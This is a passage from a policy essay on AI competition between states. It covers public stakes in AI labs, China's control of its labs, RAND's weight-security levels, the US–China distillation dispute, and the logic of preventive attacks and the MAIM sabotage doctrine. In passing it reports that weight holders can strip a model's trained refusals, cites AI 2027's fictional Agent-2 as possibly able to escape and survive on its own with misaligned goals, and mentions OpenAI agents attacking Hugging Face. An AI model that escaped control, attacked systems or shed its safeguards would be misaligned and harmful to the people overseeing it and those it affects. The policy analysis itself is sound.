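Observer reports that federal agencies committed $30.8 billion between January 2025 and late 2026 to 49 deals that gave the government shares or something similar. In June 2026, Trump raised the possibility of a public partnership with the AI companies and said it would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own a 50% stake in the large AI companies. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake in the company.

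*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalization has already begun. Kalash considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies, but says nationalization usually starts with subsidies, government purchases, export controls and small shareholdings. India, he notes, may take a stake in the AI company Sarvam after giving it public support. A lab might welcome a small public stake, because it would reassure voters and could cost less than antitrust action.

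He also warns that a government that owns part of a lab may be reluctant to investigate it, and that one that is also its customer and regulator has several conflicts of interest. He wants a separate public fund to hold any shares, with little or no voting power and no say over what models may tell people. The fund would give the public some of the profits while leaving managers in control. His account of what governments are doing is useful, but his definition of nationalization is very broad. Governments also subsidise farmers and restrict exports of machine tools, but they don't run the farms or factories.

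Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes government ownership of AI companies, whether outright or through small stakes. He argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that officials would end up deciding which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and competition would no longer show which ideas work. He would deal with the risks and profits of AI through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His argument is strong for ordinary products but less convincing for a race in which competition itself leads labs to take risks with everybody's safety, though generally applicable rules might reduce those risks too.

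The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take the companies and pay their owners nothing. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and treats control of it as a question of popular sovereignty. He points out that Anthropic's own researchers speak of a substantial chance of human extinction. If they are right, it is reasonable to ask why private owners should decide how much of that risk to accept. But the law he proposes using, the Defense Production Act, does not allow outright seizure, and the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. Confiscation would also put the labs under the same administration whose secrecy worries the Center for American Progress.

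Altman's position is somewhere between these. During the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, he said that it might be better "if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current path. A journalist quoted by Futurism judged that Altman does not want the government to nationalize the companies, at least for now. These views are compatible, since a person can prefer a public project in theory but distrust the government that would run it.

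So far, public investors have acquired more of the leading labs than governments have. Anthropic offered its shares to the public in November 2026, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*. A government that wanted to buy the whole company would now have to deal with many more owners.

### China's companies and the party

Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also competing companies, but the state has more ways to direct them and needs less justification to do so. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist the country's intelligence services. The government can also veto AI products and decide what they may tell people, as the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, observes. Under rules from 2023, companies must register many chatbots and assess their security before offering them to the public, whereas the American review is officially voluntary.

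A small state shareholding can bring more control in China than a larger one does in the United States. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. The US government's much larger stake in Intel did not include that right. A commission under Xi Jinping also oversees "military-civil fusion", the policy of making commercial technology serve the armed forces. Observer contrasts China's approach with that of the US government, which has been reluctant to attach conditions to its investments because it wants to differ from China.

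The Chinese Communist Party's power over AI companies does not mean that China has a single AGI project, and neither the country's published plans nor its handling of computing power points to one. The party uses much of this power to control what the companies publish. A state can have a great deal of control over its AI companies without using it to race towards superintelligence, so an analyst who treats China as one racer because the party is powerful is assuming that the party has chosen to race.

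The James Madison Institute fears that the American system could come to look like the Chinese one. If officials can hold up a lab's revenue, they can demand concessions, at first for good reasons such as better security and later over what a model may say. There is no public evidence that Washington has made demands about what a model may say as a condition of release, but the rules of its review are secret, so outsiders cannot easily check.

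### Is the state racing yet?

| | A single national project | United States, late 2026 | China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of the leading labs | The state, or a joint venture with it | Private investors and stock-market shareholders | Mostly private investors, sometimes with a small state stake |
| Who chooses what to build | Officials, or managers working for them | Company managers | Company managers, within the party's policies |
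| Who can stop a release | Officials | The company; the Commerce Department did so once through export controls | The company or its regulators |
| Leading projects | One | At least three: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Several, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI |

In the United States, the main competitors in AI are still companies. They choose the research, employ the researchers and raise most of the money, while the government buys what they produce. In June 2026 Trump instructed the national security agencies to work with industry so that agency staff could use the most advanced models. He would have had less need to do this if the government had a better model of its own. A secret government project is possible, but one that could compete with the leading labs would need huge numbers of chips and many of the same engineers, so people in the industry would probably notice.

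Yet Washington regulates AI companies while also wanting the United States to win the race. Trump's order of 2 June aims at "global AI dominance". The government treats other countries as rivals when it restricts China's supply of chips, and it can keep an American model away from foreigners. At home it can delay a lab, but it has much less power to speed one up. Officials could change that by paying for the largest training runs and choosing what the labs work on, neither of which would require the government to buy shares.

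## What changes when a rival state can steal the model?

Even a government that neither owns nor directs its country's AI labs has a reason to care about their security, because a foreign government may try to steal their models. The 2013 model of rival teams leaves out theft, which is a tolerable simplification for companies subject to the same law. A company that copied a competitor's weights would risk a lawsuit, a ban on selling the result and prison for the people involved, but no court can make a foreign intelligence service return stolen weights or stop using them.

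Intelligence services also have far more resources than a company. RAND, an American research organisation, reports in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the Pentagon budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and that even North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million. An agency can reuse its tools on new targets, so each further theft costs it relatively little. It can also bribe or blackmail employees, or get its own people hired. RAND listed 38 methods that could help an attacker reach a lab's weights, and judged that eight were probably beyond criminals and disgruntled employees but feasible for leading states.

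### RAND's five security levels

RAND focused on weights because they contain most of what a lab has paid for. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but RAND estimated that anyone with such weights could produce about 750 words for less than half a cent.

After interviewing 32 experts, RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the attacker's skill and resources. For each class it defined a security level, SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop most attacks in that class. These levels have become the usual way to discuss how well a lab protects its models.

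| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the lab's own employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
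| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

The same government could mount either an SL4 or an SL5 attack, depending on how badly it wants the target. The leading states can each carry out more than a hundred standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would presumably make stealing the leading lab's weights one of its few top priorities, so the lab would need SL5.

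In mid-2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and thought labs would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

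The labs seem to be well short of SL5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies are generally believed to be at levels 2 to 3, and that quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to get them to 4 or 5. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4, though she said nobody had stated this publicly. These are informed guesses, not audits, but they fit Aschenbrenner's complaint that labs treated security as an afterthought. According to the newsletter *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the highest level into a standard that companies could adopt, while the labs' own security teams try to improve without slowing development.

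It is hard to say how often states have stolen model weights. No one has shown that a foreign intelligence service was behind the leaks RAND cites, which involved models from Meta and the French company Mistral. But many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public.

### Weights, ideas and outputs

"Stealing AI" can mean taking a model's weights, taking the research ideas behind it, or training another model on its outputs.

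A thief who takes the weights has the finished model. The file for a leading model is terabytes in size, so moving it takes time and may set off an alarm. But a thief can also take models the lab hasn't released, including its most advanced internal systems.

Research ideas, such as a better way to structure or train a model, are much easier to steal, because many employees need to know them and an engineer can memorize them. However, they are useful only to someone with the chips and researchers to build a model from them. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies but gain little, because Russia has no notable AGI project.

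Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation, and it requires no break-in. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, producing an imitation without ever seeing the strong model's weights. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so the controversy is about doing this to a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of use. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes distillation, which may be one reason people confuse distillation with weight theft.

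A defence against one way of stealing a model may not stop another. A lab can prevent distillation of its best model by keeping it off the market and giving up the revenue, but a spy inside its network could still take the weights. Storing the weights in an isolated vault would not stop paying customers from collecting the model's answers.

### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026, OpenAI warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was using distillation to replicate the performance of its models. Anthropic made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs. In April, the White House made its own accusation. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* that a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described campaigns that used tens of thousands of surrogate accounts to avoid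 detection.

In July Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of using Anthropic's Fable model to help develop its new model, Kimi K3. Some industry experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of Kimi K3's abilities, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed accusations on 8 September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate, and claimed that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled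 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have got the dates wrong.

A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman called the US accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

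The charge of a double standard has some merit. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that one could accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of training on pirated books and scraped articles. It also cites a claim in the South China Morning Post that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model to generate early training data. But Moonshot publishes its weights, whereas the American labs sell access on terms that forbid this use.

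The advisory says that the distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it. If the Chinese companies distilled American models to save time and money, they acted as commercial competitors, and the dispute reached the two governments largely because ordinary lawsuits offered little remedy. Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms may not freely supply. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that members of Congress were also considering penalties.

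Bessent also said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. A lab that only imitated would probably stay behind, but these companies can combine distillation with their own research. Even if they never get ahead, a close follower is a serious problem for a leader that needs a long lead.

### What theft does to a race

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base one of their arguments on the possibility of theft. They doubt that a slight lead in AI would give a state a decisive strategic advantage. It might need to be many steps ahead, and a rival that can steal the leading model may never fall that far behind. A state that races therefore gains less than supporters of racing expect, and it still takes on the added risk of an accident.

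As an invented example, suppose that a crash programme would lengthen a country's lead from four months to twelve, but that its rival has a 75% chance of stealing the finished model, which would reduce either lead to zero. The programme then adds two months to the expected lead instead of eight. But a government that thinks a twelve-month lead would be decisive still has a 25% chance of getting one, and might consider the programme worthwhile.

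A stolen model also goes out of date as the victim keeps working on newer ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that the thief needs enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it. They accept that better security, perhaps with AI's help, might eventually keep thieves out. An intelligence explosion might also let the leader pull ahead again after a theft, although they think it would make losing control of the AI more likely.

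*AI 2027* illustrates these problems with a story. Chinese intelligence believes it can steal model weights from OpenBrain, the leading American lab, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. It can steal the current model, Agent-1, which would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%, or wait for a better one and risk losing the chance. It waits, and in February 2027 it steals Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, while its Chinese rival, which has less computing power, is still catching up.

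In the story, the theft intensifies the race. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. Nobody in Washington concludes that racing has become less worthwhile. A scenario is not evidence of what governments would do, and its authors warn that their forecast is much less certain after 2026. Still, it points to a weakness in the argument from theft. A government that expects to lose its lead may slow down, but it may also hurry to use the lead while it lasts.

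Theft could make a race more dangerous even if it made winning less attractive. The 2013 model with public information implies that a theft that closed the gap would make the leader less careful. It would also give the AI to people who had not done the leader's safety work. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape and survive on its own. A thief who copied the weights would get that ability and any misaligned goals, but not the team's test results.

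Some of a lab's safeguards are in the model's weights, because training has taught the model to refuse certain requests. Others, such as monitoring users and banning accounts, work only while the lab runs the model on its own computers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people who hold a model's weights can remove its trained refusals. The article is about models whose developers publish the weights, but a thief could do the same with stolen weights. Anthropic and Kratsios say that distilled models lack safeguards as well. This is plausible, because a developer distilling a model chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals, though both Anthropic and Kratsios have an interest in making the claim.

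A leader that expects theft therefore has a reason to publish its safety research, even if it keeps everything else secret. It also has a reason to improve its security before it builds a dangerous model, since a pause for safety tests achieves little if the rival can take the untested model and carry on.

### What better security costs

Security slows research. RAND warns that SL4 requires labs to sacrifice significantly more productivity and convenience than the lower levels do, and that some SL5 measures could take years. Its experts disagreed about whether labs must cut the number of people with access to the weights, perhaps to the low tens. A lab that did this alone could lose ground to its American competitors, so companies in a race are tempted to skimp on security, as they are on other precautions. A government could remove that temptation by requiring the same level of security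 from every leading lab, although this would give it more control over them.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge what a lab is doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race encourages secrecy, while public debate about AI needs openness. In *AI 2027*, employees of OpenBrain must obtain security clearances. Some foreigners and people with suspect politics lose their jobs or their access, as do people sympathetic to AI safety, who officials fear will become whistleblowers. The government later wiretaps employees and catches the last Chinese spy, but by then few people who might object are left at the company.

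Measures against distillation could have a milder version of this effect. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise labs to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. An independent researcher who tests a model with thousands of questions might be mistaken for a distiller and unknowingly study altered answers.

A data centre built to keep foreign agents out would also be harder to open to foreign inspectors, which would complicate verifying any treaty. Outside evaluators could still test a model through the kind of software RAND recommends, which lets people use a model without being able to copy its weights.

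## Would a state attack or sabotage a rival's AI project?

A government that cannot steal its rival's best model may try to stop the rival from finishing it. Political scientists call an attack preventive when it aims to keep a rival from becoming stronger later, and pre-emptive when it answers an attack that seems about to begin. Hackers could carry out a preventive attack on an AI project without bombs, by corrupting a training run or shutting down the cooling in a data centre. The victim might mistake the damage for an ordinary fault.

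There is no public evidence that any state has attacked another's AI project to keep it from building AGI. Forecasts therefore depend on theories about why wars start and on how governments responded to each other's nuclear programmes.

### Why a promise may not prevent a war

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that roughly agree on how a war would end should both prefer a settlement that gives each side about what it would have won. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives several reasons they sometimes fight anyway, including the commitment problem. A deal that both sides prefer to war can fail because one of them will later have a reason to break it, and both know this. A rising power may sincerely promise not to use its future strength, but once it is strong it can demand more, and no court will enforce the promise. The declining state may then fight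 while its chances are still good, even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because the peace terms it would have to accept later may be bad enough.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows why large, rapid shifts in power are dangerous. In a hypothetical example, two countries, A and B, divide something worth 1 this year and 1 next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes everything in both years, but each side loses 0.2 from the war itself. A has a 70% chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 to A.

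By next year, A's chance of winning will drop to 20%, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting over what remains. A would then settle for 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Even if B gives up everything this year, peace is worth only 1.1 to A, so A attacks now. Both countries would do better if B could promise 0.4 next year, because A would get 1.4 in total and B would get 0.6 instead of 0.4 from war. But next year B will have no reason to give A more than 0.1. If A's chance of winning fell only to 50%, A could count on 0.4 next year without any promise, and B could avoid the war by making concessions now.

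An intelligence explosion might shift power faster than anything in history. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and finds two main difficulties. First, penalties that restrain a country today may not restrain it once it has overwhelming power. A fine that looks enormous now could be trivial after AI has multiplied the size of the economy. Second, intentions change. A president who makes a promise will leave office, and may become more ambitious when dominance is within reach.

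Rivals might also blame a government for what its companies do. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers, in reacting to DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, treated the abilities of private firms as an extension of American state power. An adversary might therefore attack a commercial lab's project even if Washington had no project of its own.

Fearon, whose theory explains the danger, is sceptical that it applies here. Besides his doubts about disarming a nuclear rival, he points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that new weapons have to go through procurement and production, however good the design. If he is right, power would shift more slowly than the data centres' output suggests, leaving more time to bargain.

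### What states did about the bomb

American officers discussed preventive war while the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. In 1950 the Air Force suspended Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites within a week. President Truman rejected preventive war. In 1963 Kennedy's envoy sounded out Moscow about stopping China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested a bomb the next year. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never attacked them.

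Other governments did attack:

| Year | Attack | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up heavy-water equipment at Vemork, in German-occupied Norway | Production stopped for months |
| 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor | Iraq began a larger, secret programme |
| 2007 | Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in Syria | Syria did not rebuild it |
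| About 2010 | Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts trace to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges | Iran replaced about 1,000 machines and carried on |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites | Heavy damage, with disagreement about the length of the delay |

None of these targets belonged to a state with nuclear weapons. The United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, so their position resembles the cases in which leaders discussed an attack and decided against it. The successful attacks caused delays of varying length, and the one on Iraq may have made its government more determined.

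Data centres have already become military targets. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran's military and senior leaders in February 2026, Iran retaliated with missiles and drones, and in March it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. It did so as part of a war already under way, not to keep anyone from building AGI. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect the enormous new AI campuses to become high-value targets in future wars.

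### The idea enters writing about AI

Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a competitor who was losing might launch a desperate strike rather than accept defeat, and that the leader might strike first because it expected this. He warned that even a precise strike on a rival state's project could start a wider war, and might fail if the other government had taken precautions. He thought conflict between companies or academic teams would probably cause much less direct destruction.

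Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, brought the idea to a much wider audience. In a March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called for an international ban on large training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was willing to accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban.

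Yudkowsky's reason differs from that of a state that fears falling behind. He believed that anyone who built superintelligence under present conditions would very probably kill everyone, so it made no difference which country did it. He wanted every government to stop, and did not propose that one bomb a rival's data centre while continuing to build its own.

### When would an attack be worth it?

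Suppose a government considering an attack keeps 0.5 of everything it values if no rival dominates the world, and only 0.1 if one does. It assigns probability q to a rival being close to domination. An attack would prevent domination with probability p, but would reduce what the government keeps by c, which includes the risk of retaliation.

If the government doesn't attack, its expected payoff is 0.5 − 0.4q. If it does, domination happens only if the rival was close and the attack fails, so the expected payoff is 0.5 − 0.4q(1 − p) − c. Attacking therefore has the higher expected payoff when c is below 0.4pq. The table applies this rule to several kinds of attack, with invented values for p and c.

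| Attack | Chance that it works (p) | Cost (c) | How sure the government must be (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sabotage | 0.3 | 0.01 | More than 8% |
| Open cyberattack | 0.4 | 0.05 | More than 31% |
| Missile strikes | 0.6 | 0.15 | More than 63% |
| Missile strikes with a higher risk of nuclear war | 0.6 | 0.25 | Never worth it |

Doubt about the rival's progress weakens the case for acting in direct proportion. With the missile strikes in the third row, the largest loss the government would accept is 0.24 if it is certain, 0.12 if it thinks the chance is even, and 0.024 if it thinks the chance is one in ten. Sabotage that carries only a small loss can be worthwhile at much greater levels of doubt than bombing can. Governments may therefore interfere with each other's projects long before they would consider a war.

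A government that is unsure may still have reason to attack now rather than wait, though. Suppose that it is only 30% sure today, but an attack would have a 60% chance of destroying the project. In a year it will be 90% sure, but the rival will have dispersed its computers and the chance of success will be 10%. The highest cost at which an attack is worth making falls from 0.072 to 0.036. An attack that costs 0.05 is therefore worth making today but not in a year, even though the evidence will be stronger by then.

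The example assumes that a rival that succeeds will always dominate the other state. If the government instead expects the rival to lose control of its AI, with disaster for everyone, the 0.1 becomes 0 and the limit rises to 0.5pq. But an attack might delay the rival by only a few months, in which case p should be low even if every missile hits.

### How likely did RAND think it was?

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND made the most thorough study of these conditions, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They asked what AGI would mean for peace if rapid technical progress continued, and concluded from three scenarios that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They kept this conclusion in the final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

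The study identifies four things that affect the decision. Two are how well an attack would work and how much it would cost, which correspond to p and c in the example. The other two are the expected shift in the balance of power and whether the government thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable. These determine how much the government expects to lose if it does nothing.

According to passages quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger increases further if they expect the change to be rapid and the first country to keep its advantage. Slow adoption by armies and industries would reduce the danger, because countries that were behind could hope to catch up. All these conditions concern what leaders believe, and those beliefs could be wrong.

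Burdette and Demelash also judged that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The state that is behind has more to fear, but a state that already had AGI might be better at finding and disabling a rival's project (a higher p in the example) and at protecting itself from retaliation (a lower c). It would also have seen what AGI could do, whereas a government trying to prevent the first AGI would have to act on a forecast.

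This complicates Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a long American lead on safety work. If China started to catch up during that time, the United States would have to either accept the loss of its monopoly or attack.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter, saw a dilemma for people who advise governments. They have good reason to tell leaders how powerful AI may become, but leaders who believe them may be more willing to attack. A RAND exercise gives this worry some support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive American response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. The participants did not have to live with the results of their choices, but the exercise suggests that a low estimate of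 the risk of attack could quickly become outdated if leaders' views changed.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. They proposed a system of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It was named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

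In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford sets out the reasoning before he criticises it. If superintelligence would let the first country to build it dominate the rest, its rivals would have a strong motive to sabotage the project. A government that knows its bid for dominance would provoke sabotage has less reason to make one.

Hendrycks and his co-authors added that a state could fear a rival's failure as much as its success, and so would want to stop the project either way. If the rival kept control of its superintelligence, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, the AI could destroy everyone.

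They described a ladder of responses, each more open and more violent than the last:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where it is vulnerable.
2. Insiders secretly tamper with the model or its training data, or hackers degrade the training so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles or aircraft strike the data centre itself, though Hendrycks and his co-authors thought that this would probably be unnecessary.
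5. The state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or moves towards a wider war.

Several measures were meant to keep this arrangement stable. Governments would tell each other which steps they might take and which projects would provoke them, so that nobody mistook a warning for the start of a war. They would distinguish bids for superintelligence from ordinary AI services. Large data centres would stand far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Inspections, perhaps partly done by AI, could reassure each side about the other's work.

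*Superintelligence Strategy* also opposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI, which a congressional commission had recommended a few months earlier. It argued that a huge government site would be easy to find and that China was unlikely to wait passively for the project to succeed.

Hendrycks and his co-authors thought MAIM already described the position of the leading AI powers, because those powers' AI projects are easy to sabotage. They also wanted governments to adopt it deliberately. A critic might agree that states will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects and still think it a terrible idea to base security policy on that temptation.

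### Can a state see what its rival is doing?

A threat of sabotage deters a rival only if the state making it can tell when to carry it out. The political scientist Jason Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, acknowledges. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what runs inside it. A better training method might also produce a large advance without any new construction. DeepSeek publishes much of its work, yet many Americans were surprised by how capable its R1 model was when it was released in January 2025.

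Rendall and colleagues also argue that two governments may disagree about who is ahead, because they cannot count AI as they count aircraft or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. Both may therefore think that they would win a war. One of them might not know, for example, that the other had already broken into its networks.

Oscar Delaney replies in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the weak security that makes theft from the labs easy also makes deterrence more workable. China has capable intelligence agencies and strong reasons to follow American progress, and American projects probably cannot keep their technical developments secret from it. If the labs reached the highest of RAND's security levels, they would protect their weights, but a foreign government whose restraint depended on good information might no longer be able to follow their progress.

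Delaney also gives a counterargument. More of China's influential figures than America's seem to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence simply by becoming larger. If they kept this view and were wrong, China could learn plenty about an American project from satellites and spies and still fail to see the danger, because its officials would set q too low.

He divides the case for MAIM into three premises. China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, it must be willing to sabotage the project to prevent this, and the United States must back down in response. He gives the first about a 70% chance of being true. If we assume, for illustration, that each of the other two also has a 70% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three are true is about 34%.

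### Where is the red line?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear test is easy to recognise. A government that attacks too early may destroy a harmless project, but if it waits too long, the rival may already have an AI that can defend it.

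Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed focusing on what they called intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with little or no human help. This is more specific than "superintelligence" and comes earlier. But AI already does much of the engineering in the labs, and people may hand over the rest one task at a time, so two governments could agree that full automation would be intolerable but disagree about whether it had begun.

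Researchers at MIRI tried to fix this part of the proposal. They called for an earlier line, drawn before a project could set off an intelligence explosion, and for better ways to check that nobody had crossed it. An earlier line leaves time for warnings and limited sabotage, but it would also forbid a wider range of useful work. The more the line depends on things inspectors can measure, such as computing power, the more MAIM resembles an arms control agreement backed by a threat.

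A defender could reply that deterrence has often worked without exact red lines. During the Cold War, neither side knew precisely what would cause the other to use nuclear weapons, and the uncertainty made both cautious. The comparison is limited because Soviet and American leaders could be cautious by preserving the status quo, whereas in an AI race the status quo changes every few months, when a company releases a new model.

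### Are there too many targets?

Mazarr also considers the threat implausible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Anyone who accepts this would expect a strike to anger the rival greatly but delay its AI project only modestly.

If only a few sites can train the most advanced models, though, an attacker could succeed by damaging just those sites or their power supply. The trend towards giant campuses that Vogt and Kollars describe supports this argument for now. The argument would weaken if developers learned to spread training over many sites, or if a breakthrough allowed smaller computers to do the same work.

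The number of targets also depends on policy. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centres, because an attack that is likely to fail is less tempting. But MAIM requires data centres to stay vulnerable, since a government with an invulnerable project has no reason to fear sabotage. Cold War strategists faced the same choice, and in 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences because they thought mutual vulnerability kept the peace.

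If only one country hardened its data centres, it might feel safe enough to race, while its rival would have to decide whether to strike before the work was finished. The transition to resilience could therefore be more dangerous than the situation before or after it.

### Would sabotage lead to war?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr responded to MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (RAND, 2025). Mazarr writes in his later essay that their main worry was that the doctrine would commit both countries to threatening to start a war in ambiguous conditions. He adds that the threat could encourage racing. A country that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could use it to block the strike, so both sides would want to get through the vulnerable period quickly.

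Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that states would be drawn to sabotage even without MAIM, because no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent superiority. They argue that, with the right measures, governments could direct this impulse into a more predictable form of deterrence. On this view, critics should compare MAIM with secret, improvised sabotage rather than with peace.

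That comparison is fair if leaders already think about AI in this way, but if they don't, a famous doctrine of sabotage may lead them to start. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility that states might build such trust deliberately.

Secret sabotage, one of the lower steps of the ladder, works best when the victim does not notice it, but a victim will not change course because of a threat it has not noticed. If the saboteur reveals itself, the victim may feel obliged to retaliate. The attacker can try to send a private warning after a small, deniable attack, but the victim then has to guess whether a larger one will follow.

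Victims could also blame the wrong party. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had attacked a Chinese lab instead, the Chinese government might have found it hard to believe that no American official was responsible.

### Critics look for alternatives

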